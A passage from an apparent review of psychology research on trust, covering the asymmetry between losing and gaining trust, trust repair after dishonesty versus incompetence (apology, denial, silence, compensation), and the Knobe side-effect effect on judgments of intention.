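In *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) tried to separate the two explanations by surveying 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Overall, bad events affected trust more than good ones, but British opinion leaned against the technology, so either explanation could account for the overall result. They therefore compared people with different attitudes to the technology.

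| Attitude to modified food | If bad news always counts for more | If agreeable news counts for more | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed | Bad outweighs good | Bad outweighs good | Read events in line with their opposition |
| Undecided | Bad outweighs good | Neither | Bad outweighed good |
| In favor | Bad outweighs good | Good outweighs bad | Read events in line with their support |

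Confirmation bias explains most of this pattern, but not the responses of undecided people, who had no firm belief for bad news to confirm. Their responses are the survey's best evidence for Slovic's principle. But someone who is undecided about modified food may still expect regulators to do their job, and a failure would then be more surprising than a success.

The asymmetry can also reverse when people like the thing in question. In a second experiment by White and colleagues, 252 people read messages about a vitamin, and good news changed their view of the risk more than bad news did. Eiser and White report a similar reversal with six good and six bad events. The bad events had more effect than the good ones when participants thought they had happened in the nuclear industry, but less when participants thought they had happened in the pharmaceutical industry. The published account, *Information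 Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry* (White and Eiser, 2005), is more cautious, describing a weaker asymmetry for pharmaceuticals and a reversal for news about policies.

These results fit poorly with the phone-app study by Li and colleagues, in which facts that contradicted an initial impression counted for more. This may be because people have had years to gather arguments for their opinions about nuclear power, and can use them to explain away contrary news. Participants in the phone-app study had formed their impression of an imaginary employee only the day before, so they would have had no such arguments to draw on.

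The 1986 Chernobyl disaster provided a rough test. Eiser and two colleagues had surveyed people living about 16 kilometers from a different nuclear plant shortly before the accident, and they surveyed the same people again afterward. Opposition to nuclear power had grown only modestly, and people's earlier attitudes still predicted their later ones well. The survey measured attitudes to the technology, not trust in the managers of the local plant, who had no part in the accident. Still, if bad news destroyed trust instantly, a disaster on that scale might have increased opposition more.

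Eiser and White add that trust would soon disappear if people gave up on others after one failure. Trust in public institutions fell steeply from the 1950s to the 1970s, but leveled off afterward and in some cases rose. This is evidence against only the most extreme version of the principle. If a bad event lowers trust ten times as much as a good one raises it, trust can still hold steady as long as good events are ten times as common.

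### Single events and general policies

Slovic's items mixed single events, such as an accident at a plant in another state, with general policies, such as careful training of employees. White and Eiser sorted the items into these two groups and reanalyzed the answers, then ran a smaller study with new items written to make the distinction clearer. The table shows the average change in trust for nuclear plants. Slovic's scale runs to 7 points in each direction and the newer study's to 3, so only the ratios are comparable.

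| News | Fall after bad news | Rise after good news | Fall divided by rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovic's items: events | 5.10 | 2.50 | 2.0 |
| Slovic's items: policies | 4.35 | 3.64 | 1.2 |
| New items: events | 1.55 | 0.83 | 1.9 |
| New items: policies | 1.68 | 1.69 | 1.0 |

The asymmetry was large for events in both studies but absent for policies in the second. White and Eiser had expected policies, whether good or bad, to affect trust more than events, because a policy covers many occasions and so reveals more about the people in charge. Good policies did raise trust more than good events, but a single bad event lowered it about as much as a bad policy, or more.

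Diagnosticity can explain this difference. A good policy amounts to a series of good acts, like the returned wallets that gradually made up for a theft, so it reveals more than one good act does. A single falsified record already reveals so much that a policy of falsifying records adds less. This explanation depends on people believing that managers will carry out the good policy, and someone who distrusts the managers may not believe this.

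### Mistakes that raise trust

A bad outcome doesn't always lower trust. People who manage a hazard have to judge whether a warning sign is real, and signal detection theory sorts the results into four kinds. They can detect a real danger (a hit) or overlook it (a miss), and when there is no danger they can raise a false alarm or correctly give the all-clear.

White and Eiser (2006), in *Marginal Trust in Risk Managers*, applied them to trust in two experiments. In a nuclear example that Eiser and White describe, participants read about all four outcomes, once with managers who told the public and once with managers who did not. Trust was higher when the managers told the public. It was also higher when they were cautious, after hits and false alarms, than after misses and all-clears. Whether the managers had judged the danger correctly made no reliable difference.

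The main reason was the false alarm, in which managers shut the plant and warned residents because of a faulty warning system. Trust rose, and by more than when managers openly dealt with a real danger. Managers lost trust when they correctly detected a danger but kept quiet about it. Trust fell heavily only when they missed a danger and then concealed it. It fell much less when they publicly admitted that they had ignored signs of corrosion before a toxic leak.

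White and Eiser explain the results by diagnosticity. Managers who cared mainly about output would seldom stop a nuclear plant and alarm the neighbors over a doubtful reading, so those who do it show that they are cautious and open, even if the alarm was false. Repeated false alarms may still erode trust, but the study didn't test this because participants judged only single events.

Later work supports the broad result more than its details. White and Johnson (2010), in *The Intuitive Detection Theorist (IDT) Model of Trust in Hazard Managers*, combined seven studies and found that perceived skill at telling danger from safety, caution and openness all mattered to trust, together explaining 43% of its variation on average. But the interactions between these qualities were weak and contradictory, so it is unclear how much openness softens the effect of a missed danger.

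People judge what managers care about partly from their caution and openness, and some researchers think trust based on values is harder to lose than trust based on performance. *The Mechanism of Trust in Risk perception* (2013), a review, describes how Earle, Cvetkovich and Siegrist distinguish confidence, which rests on a record of performance, from social trust, which rests on shared values. One failure can spoil a record, but people who think a manager shares their values will make allowances. On this view, Slovic's principle holds for confidence but not for social trust. However, his list of events doesn't fit that division well. Some of the most damaging events were falsified records, a cover-up and a lie to the government, which all concern values at least as much as performance.

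### The matching problem

The main problem with these comparisons is that the good and bad events were seldom equally extreme or informative. Slovic's list includes fraud, but no act of honesty as far above the ordinary as fraud is below it. Such an act is hard to imagine, just as the opposite of being drunk at work is being sober, which is simply expected. The labels are also sometimes debatable, since the list counts effective emergency action as good news but a serious accident that managers brought under control as bad news.

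Pairing each event with its opposite doesn't solve the problem, because people still learn more from the event they expected less. A reasonable resident who is already 90% sure that a plant keeps good records will change their opinion of the managers nine times as much on learning that the records are poor as on learning that they are good. The arithmetic is the same as for the hard mathematics problem. *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organisations* (Conchie and Burns, 2008) found that open communication about risks at work raised trust among 393 student nurses less than its absence lowered it. These are exact opposites, but nurses who expect their managers to be open would learn little from finding that they are.

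A fair test of whether trust is easier to lose than to win must compare good and bad events that are equally extreme and equally unexpected. Such a test is needed to find out whether the public is biased against a plant manager, but the result hardly matters to her in practice, because her accidents will be more extreme and more surprising than her uneventful days.

### Trust with money at stake

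*Of first impressions, shattered trust, and apology* notes that early studies mostly concerned hazards. Trust in an industry may work differently from trust in a person. Recent experiments with money involve a partner and make it easier to match good news with bad.

In *Vulnerability or resilience?*, Zhu, Yao and Jiang (2023) let Chinese students choose between a sure ¥10 and a gamble that would give them either ¥15 or ¥8. Some students thought a partner would choose the amount, and others thought a random draw would. In the first study, 138 students saw one outcome and then chose again. In the second, the team told 148 others that the chance of getting ¥15 was either 80% or 20%. These students had all guessed 50% earlier, so the good and bad news differed equally from what they expected. The table shows roughly how much the students' willingness to gamble changed on a 9-point scale.

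| What students learned | After good news | After bad news |
|---|---|---|
| The partner's actual choice | +0.4 | −1.3 |
| The odds that a partner would be fair | +0.7 | −0.8 |
| The result of an actual draw | +0.3 | +0.5 |
| The odds of a good draw | +0.5 | −1.7 |

The first row supports Slovic. An unfair partner lowered willingness about three times as much as a fair one raised it, although the fair choice was worth ¥5 more than the sure payment and the unfair one only ¥2 less. Surprise explains little of the gap. Students had put the chance of a good outcome slightly above one half, so surprise alone should have made a bad outcome change their estimate only 1.2 to 1.4 times as much as a good one. Instead, the estimate fell by 11 percentage points after an unfair choice and rose by 3 after a fair one. But only about 70 students dealt with a partner, and the difference in willingness was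 at the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.050).

When students learned a partner's odds instead, the asymmetry in willingness disappeared. Their beliefs shifted more after high odds than after low ones. Those who heard 80% raised their estimate from 50% to 68%, while those who heard 20% lowered theirs only to 40%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an unfair choice by a partner feels like a betrayal, which hurts more than losing the money, while learning a percentage doesn't feel like a betrayal.

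The last row shows that choices can be lopsided even when there is nobody to trust. The gamble is already a good bet at a 50% chance of ¥15, and an 80% chance only makes it better, raising the average payout to ¥13.60. A 20% chance lowers the average to ¥9.40, less than the sure ¥10, so only bad odds give people a reason to change their choice. The same thing can happen when people decide whether to trust a company, and an observer could easily mistake it for a bias in how they judge the company.

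Doheny, Roque and Lighthall (2025), in *Effects of maximum and minimum offers on reciprocity and trust perceptions*, matched good and bad behavior by amount. Their 123 participants received offers of $0 to $10 from two supposed partners and decided each time whether to keep the quadrupled sum or return half. Occasional minimum offers affected participants' behavior and their view of the partner more than equivalent maximum offers did. The result agrees with Slovic, but the participants were deciding whether to repay trust, not whether to give it. An offer of $0 may also come across as a refusal to play, and a maximum offer has no comparable meaning.

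Another repeated trust game produced the opposite asymmetry. In *How Adolescents and Adults Learn About Changes in the Trustworthiness of Others*, one partner began by returning a lot of money and another by returning little, and then both switched to a medium rate. Participants invested more in the partner who had improved, but they did not invest less in the one who had got worse. Perhaps a drop to a medium return is too mild to count as a betrayal. If so, trust resembles judgments of character, where the negativity effect can also disappear when the misconduct is mild.

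## Is trust harder to repair after dishonesty than after incompetence?

Dana's manager might learn that she claimed for a trip she didn't take because she had copied a colleague's fare onto her form by mistake. The claim would be just as false, but he would probably forgive it sooner than if she had lied. A breach of trust is an integrity violation when people attribute it to dishonesty, and a competence violation when they attribute it to a lack of skill.

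Cue diagnosticity predicts that trust will be harder to repair after dishonesty than after incompetence. In the earlier examples, returning one wallet did little to make up for keeping another, but solving one hard problem more than made up for failing another. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) make the same point in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*. People see someone who hits one home run as a home run hitter despite later strikeouts, but they also see someone who embezzles once as an embezzler despite years of honest work.

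### What an apology gives away

Earlier studies had produced conflicting results on whether an accused person should apologize or deny the accusation. After a selfish move in an economic game, an apology restored cooperation better than a denial. But political candidates accused of sexual or financial misconduct won more votes if they denied it. Kim and colleagues thought both results could be right, because an apology confirms guilt but also shows regret, which suggests that the person will do better in future. A denial casts doubt on the person's guilt but gives no sign that anything will change.

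A simple formula captures the trade-off:

trust = q × G + (1 − q) × I

Here q is the probability the observer assigns to the accusation being true, G is the observer's trust in the person if it is true, and I is that trust if it is false. An apology raises q to 1 but also raises G, while a denial lowers q and leaves G unchanged. Suppose a denial lowers q to one half. The table uses invented numbers for an observer's confidence that an accountant will handle the next tax return properly.

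| Accusation | If innocent | If guilty | After an apology | After a denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incompetence | 90% | 60% | 80% | 75% |
| Dishonesty | 90% | 10% | 20% | 50% |

When an accountant admits a mistake, her regret does more to restore trust than the admission does to damage it, because one mistake is weak evidence about her skill. But a single fraud is such strong evidence of dishonesty that she keeps more trust if the observer is left unsure whether she committed it.

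### The accountant's interview

To test this prediction, Kim and colleagues asked 200 business students to play a manager who was hiring a senior tax accountant. The students watched a videotaped interview in which the recruiter mentioned an accusation from the applicant's last firm that she had filed a return understating a client's capital gains. Some students heard her accused of not knowing the tax rules well enough, and others heard her accused of doing it on purpose. The recruiter had no proof. The applicant then either accepted responsibility, apologized and said it wouldn't happen again, or denied the accusation and blamed office politics. The table shows the students' average ratings out of 7.

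| Accusation and response | Her integrity | Her competence | Willingness to hire her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompetence, apology | 5.32 | 4.56 | 4.56 |
| Incompetence, denial | 4.27 | 4.46 | 4.22 |
| Dishonesty, apology | 2.73 | 5.74 | 3.57 |
| Dishonesty, denial | 4.39 | 5.62 | 4.45 |

As predicted, apologizing worked better than denial when she was accused of incompetence, and denial worked better when she was accused of dishonesty, although the apology's advantage in hiring was small. A general measure of willingness to take a risk on her did not reliably show this pattern.

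The competence ratings fit the explanation less well. If an apology for a mistake works by persuading people that the person will be competent in future, it should raise judgments of competence. The apology barely raised those, but it raised her perceived integrity by about a point. The students may have admired her for admitting the mistake, or suspected that the denial was a lie. Diagnosticity can accommodate this, since dishonest people seldom admit mistakes that nobody can prove, but the researchers set out to test a different account.

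A pilot study with 71 other students measured trust just before and just after the accusation, with no response from the applicant. Willingness to hire fell from 5.28 to 3.26 when the accusation was incompetence, and from 4.84 to 2.00 when it was dishonesty. *How Can It Be Made Right Again?* (Sharma, Schoorman and Ballinger, 2022) defines trust repair as any rise in trust after a breach, and complete repair as a return to the level before it. By these definitions, both responses repaired trust, but only partly.

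With the right response, the applicant received nearly the same rating after either accusation (4.56 and 4.45). But a successful denial works by persuading people that she may not have been dishonest, so the similar ratings don't show that trust is as easy to repair after dishonesty as after incompetence. Among students who heard her admit what she had done, willingness to hire her was a full point lower for dishonesty than for incompetence.

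### Blaming circumstances, or saying nothing

An accused person can also apologize but blame someone or something else. Kim, Dirks and colleagues (2006), in *When More Blame is Better than Less*, showed 189 students a similar interview in which the accountant always apologized. She regained more trust by taking the blame herself when accused of incompetence, but by blaming circumstances when accused of dishonesty. The team had expected people to doubt such an excuse, and concluded that guilt for dishonesty is so damaging that even a doubtful excuse may be worth making. Dirks explained in WashU's *Asking forgiveness is not always as easy as saying ‘I’m sorry’* that people assume someone who has done one immoral thing will probably do it again, an assumption that an excuse gives them reason to doubt.

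Companies and their lawyers often prefer to say nothing. Diagnosticity alone suggests that silence should fall between an apology and a denial. It should do better than an apology for dishonesty, because it doesn't confirm guilt, and better than a denial of incompetence, because the person may still admit fault and improve. Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007), in *Silence Speaks Volumes*, expected silence to do worse than this. They drew on research by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who found that people tend to believe a statement as soon as they understand it and reject it only afterward, if they have the time and a reason. Someone who stays silent gives people no reason to reject the accusation.

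Their first experiment reused the accountant's interview with 102 graduate students. In the second, 241 students in Singapore watched news reports about a chief executive who had asked his employees to take a pay cut and promised to give up stock worth about 10% of his own pay. They then read that he had received the stock after all, and either that he had misunderstood the terms or that he had known all along he would keep it. The table shows how willing the students were to put themselves at risk by relying on him.

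| Accusation | Apology | Denial | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompetence | 3.70 | 3.43 | 3.03 |
| Dishonesty | 2.39 | 2.83 | 2.82 |

Ferrin and colleagues averaged across the two accusations and found that silence (2.92) did about as badly as the worse of the other responses (2.91). The average is misleading, because silence worked as well as denial when the accusation was dishonesty and did worse than both other responses when it was incompetence. Perhaps readers reasoned that a man who had only misunderstood his contract would have said so.

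Both experiments also repeated the comparison of apology with denial. The next table shows the difference in perceived integrity as Cohen's d, which is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. The 2004 values are calculated from that experiment's published averages and standard deviations.

| Experiment | Apology's advantage after incompetence | Denial's advantage after dishonesty |
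|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues: accountant, 200 students | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Ferrin and colleagues: accountant, 102 students | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Ferrin and colleagues: chief executive, 241 students | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The effects are consistently in the same direction, but the largest come from a single story about an accountant. When the team changed the story, the advantage of denial after dishonesty shrank from very large to modest.

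In three experiments, Gao and Yan (2022), in *Verbal or Written?*, found that a written apology repaired trust better after dishonesty and a spoken one after incompetence. Diagnosticity doesn't obviously predict this difference. In *Repairing Broken Trust Between Leaders and Followers*, a better apology restored trust by winning forgiveness only when the breach was moderately severe and intentional.

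### When the truth comes out

Denial helps only while people are unsure. If they learn the accusation was true, q is 1 whatever the accused person said, and under the formula apology does better than denial for both kinds of violation. Kim and colleagues tested this in their second experiment. After the interview, 444 students read a ruling by the state accountancy board that the applicant was either guilty or innocent.

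| Accusation and ruling | Integrity after apology | Integrity after denial | Hiring after apology | Hiring after denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incompetence, guilty | 4.60 | 2.62 | 4.21 | 2.85 |
| Dishonesty, guilty | 2.63 | 2.72 | 4.07 | 2.82 |
| Incompetence, innocent | 5.34 | 5.07 | 5.20 | 5.31 |
| Dishonesty, innocent | 3.39 | 5.30 | 4.38 | 5.67 |

An apology can apparently make a dishonest applicant more employable without making her seem more honest. As predicted, once the board had found the applicant guilty, students were much less willing to hire her if she had denied the accusation than if she had apologized. But when the offense was dishonesty, they rated her integrity as low after an apology as after a denial.

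A denial later shown to be false also seems to turn a competence violation into an integrity violation. The applicant who made a mistake and denied it came across as no more honest than the one who deliberately filed a false return. The ruling's wording may have exaggerated this effect, because it referred to "malfeasance" even when she was accused only of not knowing the rules.

Apologizing also hurt her when the board later cleared her of fraud. Students rated her integrity almost two points lower than if she had denied the fraud. Kim and colleagues suggest that the ruling made the apology look like a lie, though students may also have wondered why an innocent person would confess.

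The rows for guilty applicants don't fit well with the claim that dishonesty is harder to repair. After an apology, students were nearly as willing to hire an applicant proved dishonest as one proved incompetent (4.07 against 4.21), and after a denial they were about equally willing to hire either. The students considered the dishonest applicant much more skilled, which may have made up for their doubts about her honesty, since an accountant has to know the tax rules. But in the Singapore experiment, students trusted the chief executive less after dishonesty than after incompetence, whatever he said. *Denial and Empathy* also cites evidence that integrity violations erode trust more than competence violations do. Dishonesty reliably does more lasting damage to a reputation for honesty, but how much it reduces people's willingness to rely on someone depends on what they need that person for.

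### Deeds instead of words

*Is Trust for Sale?*, which reports a scenario study and a laboratory experiment, found that compensation repaired trust after a competence violation but not after an integrity violation. Paying back more than the victim had lost brought no extra benefit in either case. In principle, compensation is more convincing than an apology or a denial, which people have reason to discount because it is so easy to make. But a dishonest person who has been caught may pay simply to limit the consequences, so the payment is weak evidence of whether they will be dishonest again.

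According to *A cognitive process model of trust repair* (2020), victims most need to know whether the cause of a breach is likely to recur. In two experiments, extensive apologies, compensation and structural changes, such as new rules, restored trust by making recurrence seem less likely. On this account, Dana's manager might trust her expense claims again sooner if the company started booking all its taxis centrally, though he would then be relying partly on the booking system.

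A long run of good behavior is a better test. Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, had 262 participants play seven rounds of a trust game with a partner they believed was another participant. In each round they could keep $6 or pass it to the partner, who then had $18 to share or keep. The partner returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each later round. Participants learned what the partner had chosen even when they kept their money, so everyone saw the same conduct.

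The partner also lied to half of them, promising before the first round to return $12 and before the second that this time it would really happen. Before the third round, the partner sent some participants a promise to return $9 every time, some an apology, some both and some neither. The table shows the estimated effects of the lies and of the later promise on the share of participants who passed their money, in percentage points. The column for the lies covers people who received neither a promise nor an apology before the third round.

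| Round | Effect of the lies | Effect of a promise, no earlier lies | Effect of a promise after lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | +58 | +7 |
| 4 | −15 | +35 | +12 |
| 5 | −30 | +15 | +11 |
| 6 | −36 | +7 | +10 |

In round 3, people who had heard lies were no less trusting than people who had only lost out to a selfish partner. The gap opened afterward, as the partner began to return money and the people who had heard no lies started to trust again. The lies made later good conduct count for less, as diagnosticity predicts. A partner who has lied twice to get money may well return $9 for a few rounds to get more.

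An earlier lie also removed most of a promise's effect. When there had been no lie, a promise made trust recover much faster, though by round 6 people who had received no promise trusted nearly as much. An apology on its own made no reliable difference after the breach. The accountant's apology had included a promise that the mistake wouldn't happen again, which may explain some of its success.

Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust never fully recovers after deception. But they extrapolated their estimate of a permanent 37-point gap from a handful of rounds, and the gap might have closed in a longer game. The lies also raised the share of people who passed their money in round 2 by 35 points, so more of the people who heard them handed over $6 and got nothing back. Some of their later caution could be a reaction to losing the money rather than to being lied to.

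The game also didn't test incompetence. A partner who keeps all $18 is being selfish on purpose, yet trust recovered well from selfishness when the partner hadn't lied. Deceit in particular therefore seems to make trust hard to repair, more than bad intentions in general do. Even when trust recovered, participants remained wary of the partner's motives for behaving well. When the experimenters announced the last round, in which the partner no longer had anything to gain by seeming trustworthy, participants became much less willing to pass their money.

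## Why are harmful side effects judged intentional and helpful ones not?

Whether Dana's manager forgives the false taxi claim depends on whether he thinks she made it on purpose. Judgments about purpose are also asymmetric, in that people tend to consider harmful side effects intentional more often than helpful ones. In this research, a side effect is something a person expects to result from an action but isn't aiming at. The tendency is called the side-effect effect, or often the Knobe effect, after the philosopher Joshua Knobe, who reported it in 2003.

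At the time, philosophers disagreed about whether anyone can bring about a side effect intentionally. Alfred Mele had argued that nobody can, though he later withdrew that view. Michael Bratman had argued that people sometimes can. Knobe thought it would help to find out what people ordinarily say.

### The chairman and the lieutenant

Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two versions of a story about the chairman of a company. In one version, a vice-president proposes a program that will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The program goes ahead and harms the environment. The other version replaces "harm" with "help" and is otherwise the same. Another 42 people read a story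 in which a lieutenant who cares only about taking a hill orders a squad to the top of it. Depending on the version, the order moves the soldiers into the enemy's line of fire or out of it.

| Story | Called the harm intentional | Called the help intentional |
|---|---|---|
| Chairman | 82% | 23% |
| Lieutenant | 77% | 30% |

These answers are puzzling because the chairman seems to have the same state of mind in both versions. He foresees the effect on the environment, doesn't care about it and acts for profit. People would say no both times if an effect had to be wanted to count as intentional, and yes both times if it only had to be foreseen.

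Knobe also asked how much blame or praise the agent deserved, on a scale from 0 to 6. Across the two stories, blame for the harm averaged 4.8 and praise for the help averaged 1.4. People who gave more blame or praise were also more likely to call the side effect intentional (a correlation of 0.53). Knobe suggested that the asymmetry in blame and praise might explain the asymmetry in judgments of intention.

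### How well the effect replicates

FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in a catalog of replication attempts, lists two attempts to repeat the experiment, both successful. One was part of Many Labs 2, a project that repeated 28 psychology findings in dozens of samples and confirmed only about half of them. Nearly 8,000 people read a version of the chairman story and rated on a 7-point scale how far they agreed that he had acted intentionally. Ratings averaged 5.34 for harm and 2.17 for help. This difference was larger than in Knobe's experiment (Cohen's d of 1.75 versus 1.45), and about 95% of the samples showed it reliably. Its size varied between samples by more than chance would produce.

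*Quantifying the Knobe effect* (Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder, 2026) provides the best estimate for a whole population, based on a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany who read the chairman story. Of those who read about the harm, 90.5% judged it intentional, while only 7.5% of those who read about the help judged it intentional. This 83-percentage-point gap is wider than in nearly all earlier studies, most of which used students or other volunteers.

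The gap was narrower in some groups than in others. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues' statistical model predicts that 96.6% of women born in Germany who are managers and have no religious affiliation would judge the harmful side effect intentional, and 1.3% the helpful one. For religious men who are first-generation immigrants with young children, it predicts 71.2% and 42.9%. The team tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, so these group differences need confirming. Personality made no reliable difference, although *Individual Differences, Judgment Biases, and Theory-of-Mind* had reported that extraversion did.

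Schmidt-Petri and colleagues conclude that the effect almost certainly has no single true explanation. The group differences don't establish this, because one mechanism could produce all of them if, for example, groups differ in how strongly they expect a company to protect the environment.

Most replications reuse the chairman story, so they can't show that the effect extends to other situations. Psychologists at two British universities therefore wrote 24 new stories, some with harmful side effects and some with helpful ones, and had 78 students read all of them. They repeated the experiment with another 24 stories and 52 students. In both experiments, students judged harmful side effects more intentional than helpful ones, so the asymmetry doesn't depend on one story or on comparing different groups of people.

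But on a scale from 0 to 6, the average ratings of intention were below the midpoint even for harm. The agents in these stories said they were unable to be concerned with the side effect, whereas the chairman said he didn't care about it. So the difference between harm and help is robust, but most people may call the harm intentional only when the agent is as callous as the chairman.

In one failed replication, *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, Rasouli Manesh tested eight harm stories and eight help stories on 416 Iranian students, 26 for each story, and found the asymmetry in none of them. A gap as wide as Knobe's would be hard to miss even with groups that small. It is unclear whether the culture, the new stories or the Persian word for "intentionally" made the difference.

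### Moral standards inside the concept of intention

Knobe came to think that people are not making a mistake. He and Dean Pettit proposed that moral considerations are part of how people decide whether something is intentional. Attitudes toward an outcome range from strongly against it to strongly in favor. People judge an outcome intentional if the agent was more in favor of it than a default attitude, which is roughly the one they expect anyone to have. The default depends on whether the outcome is good or bad.

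Suppose −1 means mildly against an outcome, 0 neutral and +1 mildly in favor. People expect a chairman to be at −1 toward harming the environment and at +1 toward helping it. The chairman in the story is at 0 both times, so

attitude relative to the default = 0 − (−1) = +1 for harm

attitude relative to the default = 0 − (+1) = −1 for help

He is more willing to harm the environment than he should be and less eager to help it than he should be. People therefore judge the harm, but not the help, to be intentional, even though his attitude is the same in both cases.

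Proft, Dieball and Rakoczy (2019), in *What is the cognitive basis of the side-effect effect?*, tested this account against three others. In their stories Snoj, who lives on a fictional planet, buys fertilizer to make his tree grow as high as possible. The shopkeeper warns him it will also affect the flowers nearby, and Snoj says he doesn't care. In one story the fertilizer makes a neighbor's flowers either die or multiply. In the other three it makes either blue or yellow flowers grow, and yellow is the norm on the planet. In one of these, yellow is the norm because a rule requires it, in another because everyone chooses it, and in the third because flowers there simply are yellow.

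In the first study, 320 people rated how intentional the side effect was. Separate groups rated how surprising it was that Snoj let it happen, how much they could blame him, and what attitude the planet's inhabitants normally have to that outcome. The table shows how much higher the average rating, on a 7-point scale, was for the outcome that broke the norm than for the one that followed it. The last column instead shows how much less favorable the inhabitants' usual attitude was to the outcome that broke the norm.

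| Norm | More intentional | More surprising | More blameworthy | Less favored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not killing a neighbor's flowers | 1.43 | 0.82 | 2.40 | 2.23 |
| A rule that flowers must be yellow | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.47 | 1.40 |
| Everyone plants yellow flowers | 1.10 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 1.70 |
| All flowers happen to be yellow | −0.30 | 1.20 | −0.20 | −0.40 |

Only the last column matches the first, with clear differences in the top three rows and none in the bottom one. In a final study, Proft and colleagues returned to the planet where flowers simply are yellow and added a sentence about how most inhabitants would feel about blue ones. Participants rated Snoj's blue flowers 4.35 for intention when most inhabitants would be reluctant about them and 3.18 when most would be excited. The judgment changed with the default, as Knobe's account predicts.

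This is good evidence that people compare the agent with a standard, but it is less clear that the standard has to be a default attitude. Readers who are told that most people would be reluctant about blue flowers also learn that growing them is inconsiderate. The comparison of columns is also rough, because different people supplied each column and the variation in the first was only marginally significant (p = 0.054).

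The 24 new stories are harder for the account to explain. An agent who can't be concerned with a harm is presumably neutral about it, and neutrality is more favorable than the default attitude toward harm. The harm should then count as intentional, but the average rating was on the unintentional side. Knobe could reply that "I am not able to be concerned" suggests some regret, which would put the agent closer to the default.

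### Blame as a distortion

Others think people are making a mistake. According to the psychologist Mark Alicke's culpable control model, a wrongful act provokes an immediate negative reaction, and people then exaggerate the agent's control and intention to justify the blame they already want to assign. A helpful act provokes no such reaction, so people have no reason to exaggerate.

If this is right, the effect matters in court, where a verdict can depend on whether a defendant meant to do harm. Legal training may not remove it. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde found in 2017 that professional judges saw more intention in a severely harmful side effect than in a mildly harmful one.

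The correlation Knobe found between blame and intention fits the model but supports it only weakly, since people may also blame the chairman more because they think he acted intentionally. One of the experiments with 24 stories gives better evidence. It described some agents as good people and others as bad, and participants rated the same harm as more intentional when a bad person caused it. Since the description came before the act, dislike of the agent could have affected the judgment.

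In the same experiment, however, participants did not reliably blame the bad agents more than the good ones, so it is hard to see how extra blame could have made the bad agents' actions seem more intentional. The same problem appears in the third row of Proft's table, where growing blue flowers when everyone else grows yellow ones looked more intentional than growing yellow ones, but hardly more blameworthy. As Proft and colleagues acknowledge, Alicke's model concerns a quick reaction that people may not report when someone asks them about blame later.

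Some people also blame the chairman without thinking he acted intentionally. In the German sample, the 110 people who said he had not harmed the environment intentionally still gave him an average blame rating of 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 6. *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?* (2010) likewise argues, based on six studies, that blame doesn't distort judgments of intent. Changing what the agent said about the side effect changed how intentional it seemed, which suggests that participants were considering his state of mind. The paper also questions the assumption that the chairman is neutral about the harm, because a man who says he doesn't care at all about harming the environment may sound as if he is choosing to disregard it.

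### What breaking a norm reveals

Kevin Uttich and Tania Lombrozo proposed in 2010 that people reason like scientists. When someone follows a norm, an observer learns little about their motives, because the norm is enough to explain the behavior. When someone breaks a norm, the observer infers a motive strong enough to overcome it. Proft and colleagues illustrate this with a gardener on a street full of yellow flowers. Planting another yellow one needs no explanation, but if he plants a blue one, people assume he really wanted it.

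This closely resembles cue diagnosticity. The next table uses invented probabilities for an observer who starts from even odds that a chairman cares about the environment.

| What the chairman approves | Probability if he cares | Probability if he doesn't | Observer's belief that he doesn't care |
|---|---|---|---|
| A profitable program that harms the environment | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| A profitable program that helps the environment | 99% | 95% | 49% |

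Approving the harmful program has a likelihood ratio of 9 in favor of indifference. Approving the helpful one has a ratio close to 1, because almost any chairman would accept more profit and a cleaner river. Knowingly breaking the norm therefore reveals much more about the chairman than complying with it does, just as keeping a wallet reveals more than returning one.

An experiment that varied who was affected by a side effect supports the idea that norms matter more than harm itself. In the second set of 24 stories, the side effect fell either on people or things that readers would want to protect, such as disabled children, or on ones they would not, such as imprisoned murderers. Harm seemed more intentional when it fell on the first group, but help seemed more intentional when it went to the second, which seemed less deserving. The result also fits Edouard Machery's trade-off hypothesis,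 which holds that people call a side effect intentional when the agent accepts it as a downside of reaching a goal, since readers may see helping a murderer, unlike helping a child, as a downside.

The results from Proft's fourth planet count against the account as Uttich and Lombrozo stated it, which held that breaking a merely statistical norm is also informative because it is unexpected. Participants found it more surprising that Snoj let blue flowers grow where all flowers are yellow, but they didn't think he had done it more intentionally. This is a problem for an explanation based on surprise, but not necessarily for one based on diagnosticity. If nobody on the planet minds what color flowers are, people who care about their neighbors are as likely to use the fertilizer as people who don't, so the blue flowers don't indicate whether Snoj cares about his neighbors, even though they are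 surprising.

The resemblance to diagnosticity is limited, however. Diagnosticity concerns how much an observer can learn from an act, and little is left to learn after the chairman's remark. Suppose the remark makes a reader 99% sure that he doesn't care about the environment. With the probabilities in the table, approving the harmful program raises this to 99.9%, and approving the helpful one leaves it at 99%. A difference in belief of less than one percentage point can't easily explain a gap of 60 or 80 points in how many people say "intentionally".

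Approving the harmful program shows that the chairman doesn't mind harm, not that he was trying to cause it. To judge the harm intentional, people need a further rule about what counts as intentional. In 2010 the philosopher Richard Holton argued that someone who knowingly breaks a norm breaks it intentionally, because going ahead involves a decision to disregard it. Someone who knowingly complies with a norm does so intentionally only if the norm guides them, so that they would have changed course to stay within it. By this rule, the chairman intentionally breaks a norm when the program does harm, but he doesn't intentionally follow one when it helps, because he would have approved the program anyway.

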